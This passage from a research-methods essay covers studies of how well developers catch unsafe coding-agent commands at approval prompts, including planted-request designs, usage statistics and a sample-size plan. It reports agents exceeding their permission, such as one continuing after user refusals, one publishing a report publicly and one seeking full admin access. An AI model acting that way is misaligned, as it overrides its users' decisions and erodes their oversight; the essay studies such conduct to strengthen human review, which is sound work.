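The browser studies allow a rough guess at how much low stakes could have mattered in Anthropic's experiment. The odds of withholding a password at the full-page warning were about three times as high when people used their own accounts as when they played a role. If real stakes also tripled the odds of refusing a dangerous command, the catch rate would rise from 13.6% to about 32%, and people would still miss about two thirds of the commands. Banking customers and coding testers may differ too much for this calculation to be accurate, but low stakes would need a much bigger effect to explain most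 of the misses.

People can also express caution in a study with little inconvenience. All 16 participants in the ConLeash study said they would trust that system over a language model when the system would ask them and the model would not. One explained that it was "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences". Being bothered takes a few seconds in a one-hour study, but the same person might feel differently after fifty interruptions on a working day.

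Some people try hard even when the stakes are low, just to get a good score. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) describes a public game in which people judged an agent's commands. Across 40,000 plays, they missed about a third of the threats. But players knew they were looking for threats, so their miss rate is weak evidence of how people perform at work. Some commands were also impossible to judge without more context. For example, reading the settings file `.zshrc` exposes passwords only if the developer keeps them there. People know that about their own computers, so a study using somebody else's files removes useful knowledge as well as the stakes.

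### Ways to raise the stakes

The cheapest method is to tie pay to the outcome of the work, but the researcher has to choose that outcome carefully. A bonus for speed encourages people to approve everything, while a bonus for each attack refused reveals the study's purpose and encourages them to refuse too much. A better bonus rewards a working login page in a project that has lost or leaked no data, with the data requirement listed among several ordinary standards for the job.

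A small bonus may not make participants read more carefully. Suppose careful reading adds ten seconds to each of forty prompts, participants can leave when they finish, and they value their time at $30 an hour. The extra time is then worth $3.33 to them. If they think there is a 5% chance that the session contains a harmful request, and that careful reading would catch it, then reading carefully protects an average of only 50 cents of a $10 bonus. The bonus would have to be about $67 to make the extra time worthwhile. People don't usually calculate like this, but the example shows why a few dollars are a poor substitute for the risk of leaking a company's passwords. A smaller bonus would work if participants were told that attacks are likely, but telling them would ruin the cover task.

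Participants can instead work on a copy of their own project. The researcher puts the copy on an isolated machine, replaces the real passwords with dummies and lets participants keep the finished work. They know which files matter and have a reason to want a good result. But they know the original is safe, so a deletion would do them little harm. Preparing a different project for each person takes time, and the planted requests will vary in difficulty. Employers may refuse to let their code leave the company, and a hosted agent would send parts of it to the model's provider.

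Planted requests in real accounts come closest to real stakes. The agent appears to propose a dangerous action during someone's normal work, and the study's software blocks it whatever the person answers. The main technical risk is that the block fails. Even a blocked request can do harm, because a person who catches it may disconnect the agent, change every password and alert the company's security team. Real accounts also contain information about colleagues and customers who never agreed to take part. Researchers need control over the product, extensive testing and somebody available to answer worried participants immediately.

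Existing users bring realistic habits and a sense of what the agent normally asks, but recruiting them raises the stakes only if they use their own accounts or projects. They are harder to find than general testers, and the ones who agree may be unusual. Akhawe and Felt took their Firefox data from the roughly 1% of users who had chosen to share it, and suspected that such volunteers cared less about privacy than other users. Existing users may also have saved rules that approve a planted request before they see it, so the researcher has to record or reset those rules.

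For most researchers, copies of participants' own projects are probably the best compromise. An even more useful study would measure the effect of stakes directly. It would recruit people who have a suitable project and randomly assign half of them to work on a copy of it and half to work on a prepared project of similar size. Participants' familiarity with their own projects would account for some of any difference, but the comparison would show how misleading results from prepared projects can be.

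### Deception, consent and debriefing

All of these methods work best if participants don't know that the researcher planted the danger. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested how much this concealment matters in a study of how developers store passwords, and found that telling participants that security was important had a large effect. The extra paragraph in the banking study had no such effect, perhaps because it only described a fictional doctor's concerns.

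Schechter and colleagues set a useful limit on deception by misleading participants only into thinking they were less secure than they were. The connection to the bank looked unsafe, but the study's software always connected securely and checked the bank's certificate. The software recorded whether participants entered a password, but not the password itself. Participants reported only harmless facts from their accounts, such as whether the number of pennies in the balance was odd or even. In an agent study, the same rule would allow a fake upload that sends no data, but not a real upload with a reassuring label.

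Researchers can get honest consent without revealing a study's full purpose. The bank's customers knew that the researchers would observe their actions, but not that passwords were the focus. A form for an agent study can likewise explain what the software records, who will see it and how to withdraw, and say that the researcher will explain the full purpose at the end. If participants use real accounts, they also need to know which data the study could expose, because concealing a risk like that is much harder to justify than concealing a hypothesis.

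Studies that skip consent get more natural behavior but can upset people. Schechter and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jagatic and colleagues sent students phishing emails without asking them first. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when the sender was unknown. Many recipients felt angry and violated. Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by counting warnings that would have appeared anyway, without deceiving anyone. A researcher who plants requests can't avoid it this way, because planting them involves deception.

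Participants need protection even when they are role-playing. In the banking study, a few people who were supposed to play the doctor logged in to their own accounts instead. Participants in an agent study may paste in a real password because that is the quickest way to get something working. The software should delete such details and block outside connections that the task doesn't need.

When a study uses participants' real accounts, the researcher should debrief each person as soon as they answer the planted request, even if that ends their part in the study early. Someone who approved the request may believe they have leaked their employer's passwords, and someone who refused may already be reporting an attack. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know what the study was about. If a bonus depended on avoiding the planted harm, the researcher should pay it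 to everyone during the debriefing, because those who lost it were tricked.

The ethics board needs to see the planted requests, the evidence that the block works and the plan for responding to a participant who raises the alarm. It should also ask whether the study could use a copied project to answer the same question with less risk. When participants use work accounts, the researcher must tell their employer's security team about the study in advance and should ask it not to warn staff unless something goes wrong.

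## Checking the result against real use

Even a study with copied projects and a good cover task gives only an estimate of how people behave at work. Records of ordinary use can help check that estimate, because they come from people with real files who aren't thinking about a study. But nobody has marked which of the recorded requests were unsafe.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. In August it also argued that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex, while noting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The second point weakens the first, because careful and careless users will both approve nearly everything if nearly every request is legitimate.

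Suppose two groups of people each answer 10,000 prompts, ten of which are unsafe:

| Group | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 of 10 | 291 of 9,990 | 97% |
| Careless | 1 of 10 | 299 of 9,990 | 97% |

The approval rates are identical, although one group catches nine times as many unsafe requests. Many refusals of legitimate requests are also sensible, for example when a developer would rather run a different test. People who refused all ten unsafe requests and nothing else would approve 99.9% of requests.

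A researcher who knows what share of prompts were unsafe can use the approval rate to calculate the highest possible catch rate. If 6% of prompts were unsafe, people who refused 3% of all prompts could have caught at most half of the unsafe ones. But if fewer than 3% were unsafe, they could have caught them all. Anthropic gives no estimate of the share that were unsafe.

The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests that anyone would object to. Auto mode was also new in March, so the people still answering prompts in August may have been a different group.

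Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, but only 3% of permission requests. Users don't approve everything the agent proposes, though a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a permission request does. A developer may reject a plan because it is too complicated or misses a requirement, but has little reason to refuse a request to run the tests.

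Even a refusal doesn't prove that the user prevented the action. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work. The developer felt it had found a way around the refusals. Researchers who use records of refusals need to check what the agent did next.

### People who never see the prompt

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

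As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written their own rule allowing certain shell commands, and many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. A rule allowing Python permits nearly as much as a rule allowing every command, because a Python program can delete or upload files.

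A laboratory test of an approval prompt measures what people do when they have to answer it, but people can bypass prompts in real use. Suppose people catch 60% of the unsafe actions they are prompted about, both in the laboratory and at work. If a quarter of work sessions have no prompts, and saved rules approve a third of the unsafe actions in the other sessions, people will refuse only 30% of all unsafe actions (0.75 × ⅔ × 60%). This assumes unsafe actions are equally common in all sessions, which may be wrong if people bypass prompts mainly for certain kinds of work.

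Bypassing can change which of two prompts protects users better. If users catch 70% of unsafe requests with one prompt, but half of them find it annoying and turn it off, it stops 35% of unsafe actions overall. A prompt with a 50% catch rate stops 37.5% if only a quarter of users turn it off. A laboratory study can allow for this by giving participants the same "don't ask again" button as the real product.

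People who turn prompts off may still supervise the agent in other ways. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions and experienced users more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5% for new users.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching works well when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but it is much less useful against an upload, which may finish before anyone can react.

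### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared how much harm occurred with manual approval and with auto mode. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, only from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

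Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval had a higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures are closer to what users care about than an approval rate is, because they count damage in real projects. But they are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its system flagged in each mode. These invented figures show why that matters:

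| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In this example, serious harm is equally common in both modes, but the system flags auto-mode sessions more readily. That could happen if it tended to flag sessions in which auto mode had blocked something. If it instead flagged auto-mode sessions less readily, auto mode's true advantage would be larger than the published figures suggest.

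Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or given clearer instructions. In a "manually approved" session, the user may never have seen the harmful action, because a saved rule can approve a command without asking them. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so some of the gap may come from the rules rather than people's judgment.

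The grading could also favor auto mode. If the grading model and auto mode's reviewer miss the same kinds of danger, auto mode's total will leave out the resulting harm. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgments. A better comparison would randomly assign users to a mode, sample from all their sessions and have people grade the sessions without knowing the mode. The current comparison is modest evidence that auto mode does less harm than manual approval in real use, but it provides little evidence about how often people catch an unsafe request they see.

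Collections of known dangerous actions can't provide that catch rate either. To test auto mode, Anthropic gathered 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set was useful for testing the software, which missed 17% of the actions. But the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed, so the share that employees denied would be too high an estimate of the catch rate.

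### Reviewers who approved more with experience

Code review offers a longer record of how people respond to agents. An agent that has finished some code for a shared project can submit a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before the project accepts it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The reviews came from 400 people who had each done at least ten, over about seven months in 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths:

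| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In a simpler comparison of each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in their later reviews, and 28% approved less often.

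Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers had stopped looking closely out of habit, were approving code to clear a backlog, or had good reason to trust the agents more. They favor habituation, mainly because reviewers left fewer comments as approvals rose, and the drop was largest among those whose approval rates rose most.

The drop in comments is weaker evidence of reduced effort than it seems. Reviewers often comment on problems, so reviews that approve the code probably contain fewer comments even when the reviewer has read every line. If approving reviews never contained comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4 comments throughout, the rise in approvals alone would reduce the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. That assumption is extreme, since some approving reviews do contain comments, and reviewers may also have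 put in less effort. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

The agents may well have improved, because their makers updated them during 2025. The pull requests didn't get smaller, but a change of the same size can contain fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality.

In the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone. Habituation to agents could explain this pattern, but improvements in the agents would explain it equally well.

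The researchers estimated the effects of experience and date separately for each reviewer, and found that approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. This is the best evidence that the reviewers themselves changed, but the two effects are hard to separate because each person's experience grows over time. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would raise approvals even if they were just as careful.

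The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time a pull request spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long people spent reading. A more useful test would have new reviewers judge a mix of early and late pull requests without knowing which were which. If they approved both equally often, better code could not explain the rise.

In the study, people approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience, and habituation is a plausible cause. It is uncertain how far this applies to approval prompts, because people review code as a separate task, while a prompt interrupts them.

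### What developers say they do

Interviews and surveys can reveal habits that don't appear in usage records. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. In addition, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 70.1% said in answer to another question that they paid close attention to permissions, so the result depends a lot on how researchers ask.

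The survey by Wu and colleagues, published in November, covered seven types of agent action. It found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

Developers who knew about the dangers of agents weren't more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

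Neither survey can estimate a catch rate, because people can't report dangers they never noticed. They may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review isn't a mistake, either. Both samples were volunteers, and Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed most of the rest for being completed suspiciously fast, which may have excluded some genuine developers who hurry.

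Surveys are more useful for deciding what to test. For example, 76.6% of practitioners in the October survey said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A researcher can check this by planting a deletion for some people and an upload for others.

Public reports of accidents are another source. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub. 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack and 83 describe a weakness that had not been shown to cause harm. Problems with user review contributed in 105 of the cases. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` permits whatever that script contains.

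People seldom report the times when they stopped an agent or nothing went wrong, so these numbers are not failure rates. In 83% of the reports that show when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately, but harm that nobody noticed is unlikely to reach a public forum.

The reports include realistic mistakes that a study could copy. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. On many systems that symbol also stands for the user's home folder, and the agent's command deleted the folder instead. If a study planted the same mistake in a request, an attentive developer could spot it.

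### Planted tests in airports and offices

Ordinary records lack requests that researchers know to be unsafe, so a planted test supplies one. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts prerecorded X-ray images of weapons or bombs into images of passengers' luggage. The software tells screeners immediately when they have found a planted image. Many airports also use the share of planted images each screener finds to decide who needs more training.

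*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) gives typical detection rates of about 80% to 90% for planted images. These rates don't indicate how well developers would do, because looking for threats is a screener's whole job. They may not even be accurate for real weapons, since some planted images look fake. For example, a screener might recognize a gun as planted because it seems to pass through a shoe. When 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, after correction for how the researchers had chosen the images. The problem affected 65% of images planted among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those planted in bags.

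An agent test could go wrong in the same way. If planted requests use a slightly different font, appear after an unusual delay or have nothing to do with the current task, people may learn to recognize them without getting better at catching unsafe actions.

Phishing simulations are closer to approval prompts, because employees receive the emails while doing other work. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of one company for 15 months. It recorded who clicked, who then did something dangerous such as entering a password, and who reported the email. Short warnings on suspicious emails helped, but adding detailed reasons made no significant further difference.

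Employees who were offered a voluntary training page after falling for a simulated email became more likely to fall for later ones, possibly because the training gave them a false sense that the company's security staff would protect them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial with more than 19,500 hospital employees, also found that training had limited value. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference either.

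By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* reports that successful attacks halved within six months across 20 organizations. Those employees received simulations and training together, so it's unclear which helped. Given these different outcomes, it isn't safe to assume that a planted test leaves people unchanged, or that it always makes them safer.

### Planting a request in a working agent

An agent version needs control over the software that shows the prompts, as well as the ethical approval and the arrangements with employers that any test in real accounts requires. The steps are:

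1. Ask users to agree to occasional tests over several months, without telling them when. The report should say how many declined, since they may be unusually cautious or unusually busy.
2. Write a request that looks dangerous but would do no harm if it ran. For the login project, the software could create a dummy password file and propose uploading it to an address the researcher controls.
3. Show the request in the product's normal prompt and discard the command whatever the user answers. The agent's model should not see the request or the answer, because it might act on them. The software must also discard any "don't ask again" rule that the user creates in response.
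4. Choose the moment at random. If a developer answers 200 prompts a day, giving each one a 1-in-4,000 chance of triggering a test produces about one test in 20 working days.
5. If the user has turned prompts off, or a saved rule would have approved the command, record that at the chosen moment and show nothing. In bypass mode there are no prompts to trigger a test, so the software should count the actions that would normally have needed one.
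6. Tell the user as soon as they answer that the request was a test and that nothing ran, and point out the detail that made it unsafe.
7. Keep individual results from managers. People who fear punishment for missing a test may start refusing legitimate requests.

The fifth step lets the researcher calculate two results. The first is the catch rate among people who saw the request, which is the figure to compare with a laboratory study. The second is the share of all planted requests that a person would have stopped, with requests that nobody would have seen included in the total.

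A direct check on the laboratory result should use the same prompt and the same unsafe requests in both studies. If both studies randomly assign two prompts, the researcher can compare catch rates between the studies and check whether the prompt that does better in the laboratory also does better in real use.

### How repeated tests change behavior

People expect more tests after one is disclosed, just as they expect more attacks after catching one in a laboratory session. The experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* suggest that this expectation alone can improve performance. In one experiment, 81 students searched displays for two rare letters, and the researchers added extra displays that usually contained one particular letter of the two. When that letter appeared in an ordinary display, students found it 70.5% of the time without the extra displays and 78.9%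 with them. The improvement occurred even among students who got no feedback, so they probably searched differently because the letter had become more common.

Performance on the other letter, which appeared in only a fifth of the extra displays, didn't reliably improve overall. In another experiment, performance didn't improve at all on a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. Any effect on developers should be smaller when tests are a month apart, since the students saw 50 extra displays among 150 ordinary ones.

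Repeated tests are also hard to analyze. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that a record of repeated clicks mixes people who are always vulnerable with people whose behavior has changed. If only those who fail a test receive training, the trained group will start out more vulnerable and may do worse than the untrained group on the next test, even if the training helped. Later emails may also use different kinds of persuasion, so a lower click rate doesn't necessarily mean employees have learned anything.

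As in the laboratory, the main result should therefore come from each person's first planted request. But if a company plans to keep planting requests indefinitely, as airports do, any extra alertness they cause is part of the protection, so later results are relevant too.

A company can measure this effect by randomly assigning users to monthly tests or to no tests for six months. In the seventh month, every user gets one planted request of a kind neither group has seen, such as a deletion if all the earlier ones were uploads. If the group with monthly tests catches more, practice has carried over to an unfamiliar danger. The company should also compare the two groups' wrongful refusal rates.

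## Sample size, analysis and a worked study plan

Each of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment spent a session coding but made only one decision that mattered to the researchers, whether to approve a dangerous command. Rarer unsafe requests are more expensive to study because researchers must pay for more working time per decision.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a designer hopes that a new approval prompt will raise the catch rate from 13.6%, the figure in Anthropic's experiment, to 20%. Each person uses one prompt and sees one unsafe request. The number of people needed for each prompt is approximately

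*n* = [*z*(97.5%) + *z*(80%)]² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two catch rates, and *z* again converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The value *z*(97.5%) = 1.96 belongs to a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when the prompts are equally good. The value *z*(80%) = 0.84 sets the power, the probability that the study detects the improvement if it is real. Putting in the numbers gives

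*n* = 7.85 × (0.1175 + 0.16) / 0.064² = 7.85 × 0.2775 / 0.004096 ≈ 532

So the comparison takes about 530 people per prompt, or slightly more than Anthropic's whole sample split in two. The answer depends heavily on the size of the improvement, because the formula divides by its square:

| Catch rate with the new prompt | People per prompt |
|---|---|
| 16% | 3,430 |
| 20% | 530 |
| 25% | 185 |
| 30% | 96 |
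| 40% | 41 |

The researcher should base the sample size on the smallest improvement that would change a decision, such as whether to ship the new prompt. Small studies often attract notice because they happened to find a large effect, so copying the effect size from an earlier one is risky.

A smaller study, with 50 people per prompt, would detect a true rise from 13.6% to 20% only about one time in seven. When it did, it would exaggerate the improvement, because the observed gap would have to be about 15 points, more than twice the true one, to count as statistically reliable.

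Studies of this size are common. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) found that most samples had fewer than 100 people. Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith (2023), in *SoK*, examined 54 papers on developers and security and found a power analysis in only five. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, found that only 20 of those studies reported enough detail to check their power, and that 11 of the 20 had too little to detect even a large effect.

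*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a 0.5% significance level for new causal claims, which would raise the requirement from 530 to about 900 people per prompt.

### Six answers from one person

A study can recruit fewer people by showing each one several unsafe requests, but decisions by the same person are not independent observations. Someone who approves the first five requests without reading them will probably approve the sixth, so the sixth answer adds little information.

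Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between people. At *ρ* = 0, each decision tells the researcher something new. At *ρ* = 1, everyone does the same thing every time and one decision per person is as good as six. If each person makes *m* decisions, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses this formula for students taught in groups. The result, called the design effect, is how many times more observations a study needs than if they were all independent. With six unsafe requests per person and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. Each person's six decisions are worth 6/2.5 = 2.4 independent ones, so the study needs 532/2.4, or about 220, people per prompt instead of 532.

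Adding more requests soon adds little information. At *ρ* = 0.3, twenty decisions provide as much information as 3.0 independent ones, and no number of decisions can provide more than 3.3 would.

*ρ* can be estimated from a pilot or, roughly, from a published interval. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* calculates *ρ* as the design effect minus 1, divided by *m* − 1. Yan's interval for the difference between standing rules and per-action approval implies a standard error of about 6.1 percentage points, compared with 4.5 if all 483 decisions were treated as independent. Squaring the ratio of these standard errors gives a design effect of about 1.9. With seven overreach actions per person (*m* = 7), *ρ* is then about 0.15. Allowing for differences in how hard the actions were to judge raises it to about 0.2. A planning value of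 0.3 is therefore a little cautious, although developers may differ from Yan's participants.

The same arithmetic shows why the comparison between the ledger and the log was so uncertain. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per interface, but detecting the observed gap of 8 points with 80% power would take 76 per interface if each person's six decisions were independent, and 190 if *ρ* were 0.3.

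However, including six unsafe requests among sixty raises the prevalence from 1.7% to 10%, and anyone who catches one will look for others. The rates of 13.6% and 20% assumed in the calculation would then no longer apply. In scalex.dev's public game, where about 34% of the commands were threats, players missed a third of them, compared with 86% for Anthropic's testers. Some of the players' success came from simply blocking more commands. Although 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

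The 220 people would therefore answer a different question from the 530, namely how well alerted people judge requests.

### A model for repeated decisions

When people make several decisions, the analysis has to allow for careful and careless people and for easy and hard requests. A logistic mixed-effects model does both. For person *i* and unsafe request *j*, it can take this form:

ln[*P*<sub>ij</sub> / (1 − *P*<sub>ij</sub>)] = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*N*<sub>i</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sub>ij</sub> + *β*<sub>3</sub>*N*<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>ij</sub> + *u*<sub>i</sub> + *w*<sub>j</sub>

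*P*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that the person refuses the request. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of refusal, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 100%. *N*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for people with the new prompt and 0 for people with the old one, and *t*<sub>ij</sub> counts the prompts the person has answered, here starting from the fifth.

The *β* terms are fixed effects, which the researcher wants to estimate. *β*<sub>1</sub> is the new prompt's advantage at the start of the count, and *β*<sub>2</sub> is the change with each further prompt among people using the old version. The other two terms are random effects. *u*<sub>i</sub> is higher for people who refuse unsafe requests more readily than average, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is higher for requests that are easier to catch. The researcher assumes both follow bell curves and estimates how wide the curves are.

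The interaction, *β*<sub>3</sub>, shows whether the advantage lasts. If it is negative, the new prompt's lead shrinks as prompts accumulate, which is what would happen if people noticed the new prompt only because it was new. The invented figures below start from the early and late catch rates in Anthropic's experiment:

| Prompt | Catch rate at prompt 5 | At prompt 55 | *β*<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
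| Old | 17% | 5% | – |
| New, advantage lasts | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| New, advantage disappears | 30% | 5% | −0.015 |
| New, people stay alert | 30% | 30% | +0.027 |

In the second row, the odds of refusal are about 2.1 times as high with the new prompt at both measurement points, so the interaction is zero. But the new prompt's lead in refusal rate falls from 13 percentage points to 5. A company that cares about the number of leaks should look at the percentage-point difference, so a report needs to give it alongside the odds ratio.

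If half of the people see their unsafe request early and half see it late, detecting a 6.4-point change in an interface's advantage takes about four times as many people as detecting a 6.4-point advantage, or more than 2,000 per prompt. The models described in Hossain et al. and in Yan adjust for the order of the requests but include no interaction between order and interface, so they cannot show whether any interface's advantage would last.

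The term for requests matters because a study uses only a few of the unsafe requests an agent might make. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, explain that treating both people and test items as random lets the results apply beyond the items tested. But the equation above assumes that the new prompt helps equally with every request. A fuller model lets *β*<sub>1</sub> vary between requests. Suppose the true advantage varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points. A study that gives every participant the same unsafe request could then be about 20 points away from the average advantage, even with a million participants. With twelve different requests, that error shrinks to about 6 points.

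The simple formula for *n* doesn't account for this. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) notes that most power formulas don't cover studies in which a sample of people each see a sample of items. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) recommends simulation instead. The researcher writes a program that generates data with the assumed improvement, fits the planned model, and repeats this a thousand times. The power is the share of runs in which the model detects the improvement.

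If each person sees only one unsafe request, the model cannot distinguish a careless person from an unlucky one, so the researcher should leave out *u*<sub>i</sub>. If nobody in some group refuses anything, the ordinary model's estimates grow towards infinity. With a 5% catch rate, a group of 30 people has a 21% chance of containing no refusals. A Bayesian version that starts by assuming very large effects are unlikely avoids this problem.

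Survival analysis is another way to use data from a whole session. Medical researchers use it to study the time until a patient relapses, and here it would measure the time until a person's first unsafe approval. People who finish without one are counted as having lasted at least that long. The method can also include people who leave early, as long as their reasons for leaving are unrelated to how carefully they read. It is most useful when the interface has a high catch rate and the session contains several unsafe requests. At a catch rate of 13.6%, 86% of people approve the first unsafe request, which leaves little to analyze.

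### Deciding the analysis in advance

A study like this gives researchers many results to choose from, because it has several outcomes, several kinds of unsafe request, early and late positions, and different possible rules for excluding people. If a researcher makes twenty independent comparisons and no real difference exists, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

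To preregister a study, the researcher posts a dated plan in a public registry before collecting any data. *Reproducibility* (2025) says the purpose is to let reviewers tell predictions from explanations that researchers formed after seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, points to the American Economic Association's registry and to templates from OSF and AsPredicted.

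Yan's study shows why a registered plan is useful and why it should include a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would still count as harmless. Yan predicted that standing rules would save time compared with per-action approval and would match people's earlier preferences better than automated review. Neither prediction held up, and readers know this because Yan registered them. But the plan set no non-inferiority margin, so Yan could not conclude that the three designs let equal amounts of needed work go ahead, although the rates were close.

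### A complete plan for a coding agent

The following plan compares a conventional approval prompt with a new one that adds a line above the buttons describing what the action would send, delete or change. It mainly tests whether the new prompt leads more developers to refuse the first unsafe request they meet. It also estimates how much of any advantage remains through the session and into the following week.

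Participants write code at least once a week and have used a coding agent in the past month. Li and colleagues required relevant expertise for their specialist scenarios, and this study needs it just as much. The software assigns people to the two prompts in shuffled batches, separately for newer and more experienced agent users. At the end, participants take a short quiz on what the planted commands do, which helps distinguish people who didn't read a command from people who didn't understand it.

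All participants work on the same prepared project. They repair a login page, then fix several smaller faults until the supplied tests pass. A scripted agent produces about sixty prompts in ninety minutes. Participants also have to accept or correct the agent's code, so the researcher can observe whether careful code reviewers are also careful with prompts. Wu and colleagues could only ask about this in a survey.

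The software then randomly decides when each person meets an unsafe request:

| Group | People per prompt | First unsafe request | Another unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 300 | Around prompt 5 | A different kind, around prompt 55 |
| Late | 300 | Around prompt 55 | None |
| Return | 200 | Around prompt 55 of a session one week later | None |

The main comparison is between the early and late groups. If a tenth of the people in them leave before their request appears, 540 per prompt remain, just above the 532 required. The groups also allow a direct test of alerting, the effect of having already met an unsafe request. Around prompt 55, only the early group has met one, so the difference in catch rates measures that effect.

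Each person's requests come from a pool of twelve, three each of uploads, deletions, excessive permissions and suspicious installations. Real incidents are good models for these requests. Anthropic describes one agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and another that was asked to set up read-only access to billing and sought full administrative control. The requests should vary in difficulty. In the scalex.dev game, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 52.5% of attacks hidden behind a familiar script name such as `npm run analyze`, even though the screen had shown the script's contents. The software uses each request equally often with each prompt and in each position, and places it where it makes sense in the work.

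The main outcome is whether the person refused the first unsafe request. The prompt includes the usual "don't ask again" button, and if a rule saved that way lets the action through, it counts as not refused. The other outcomes are:

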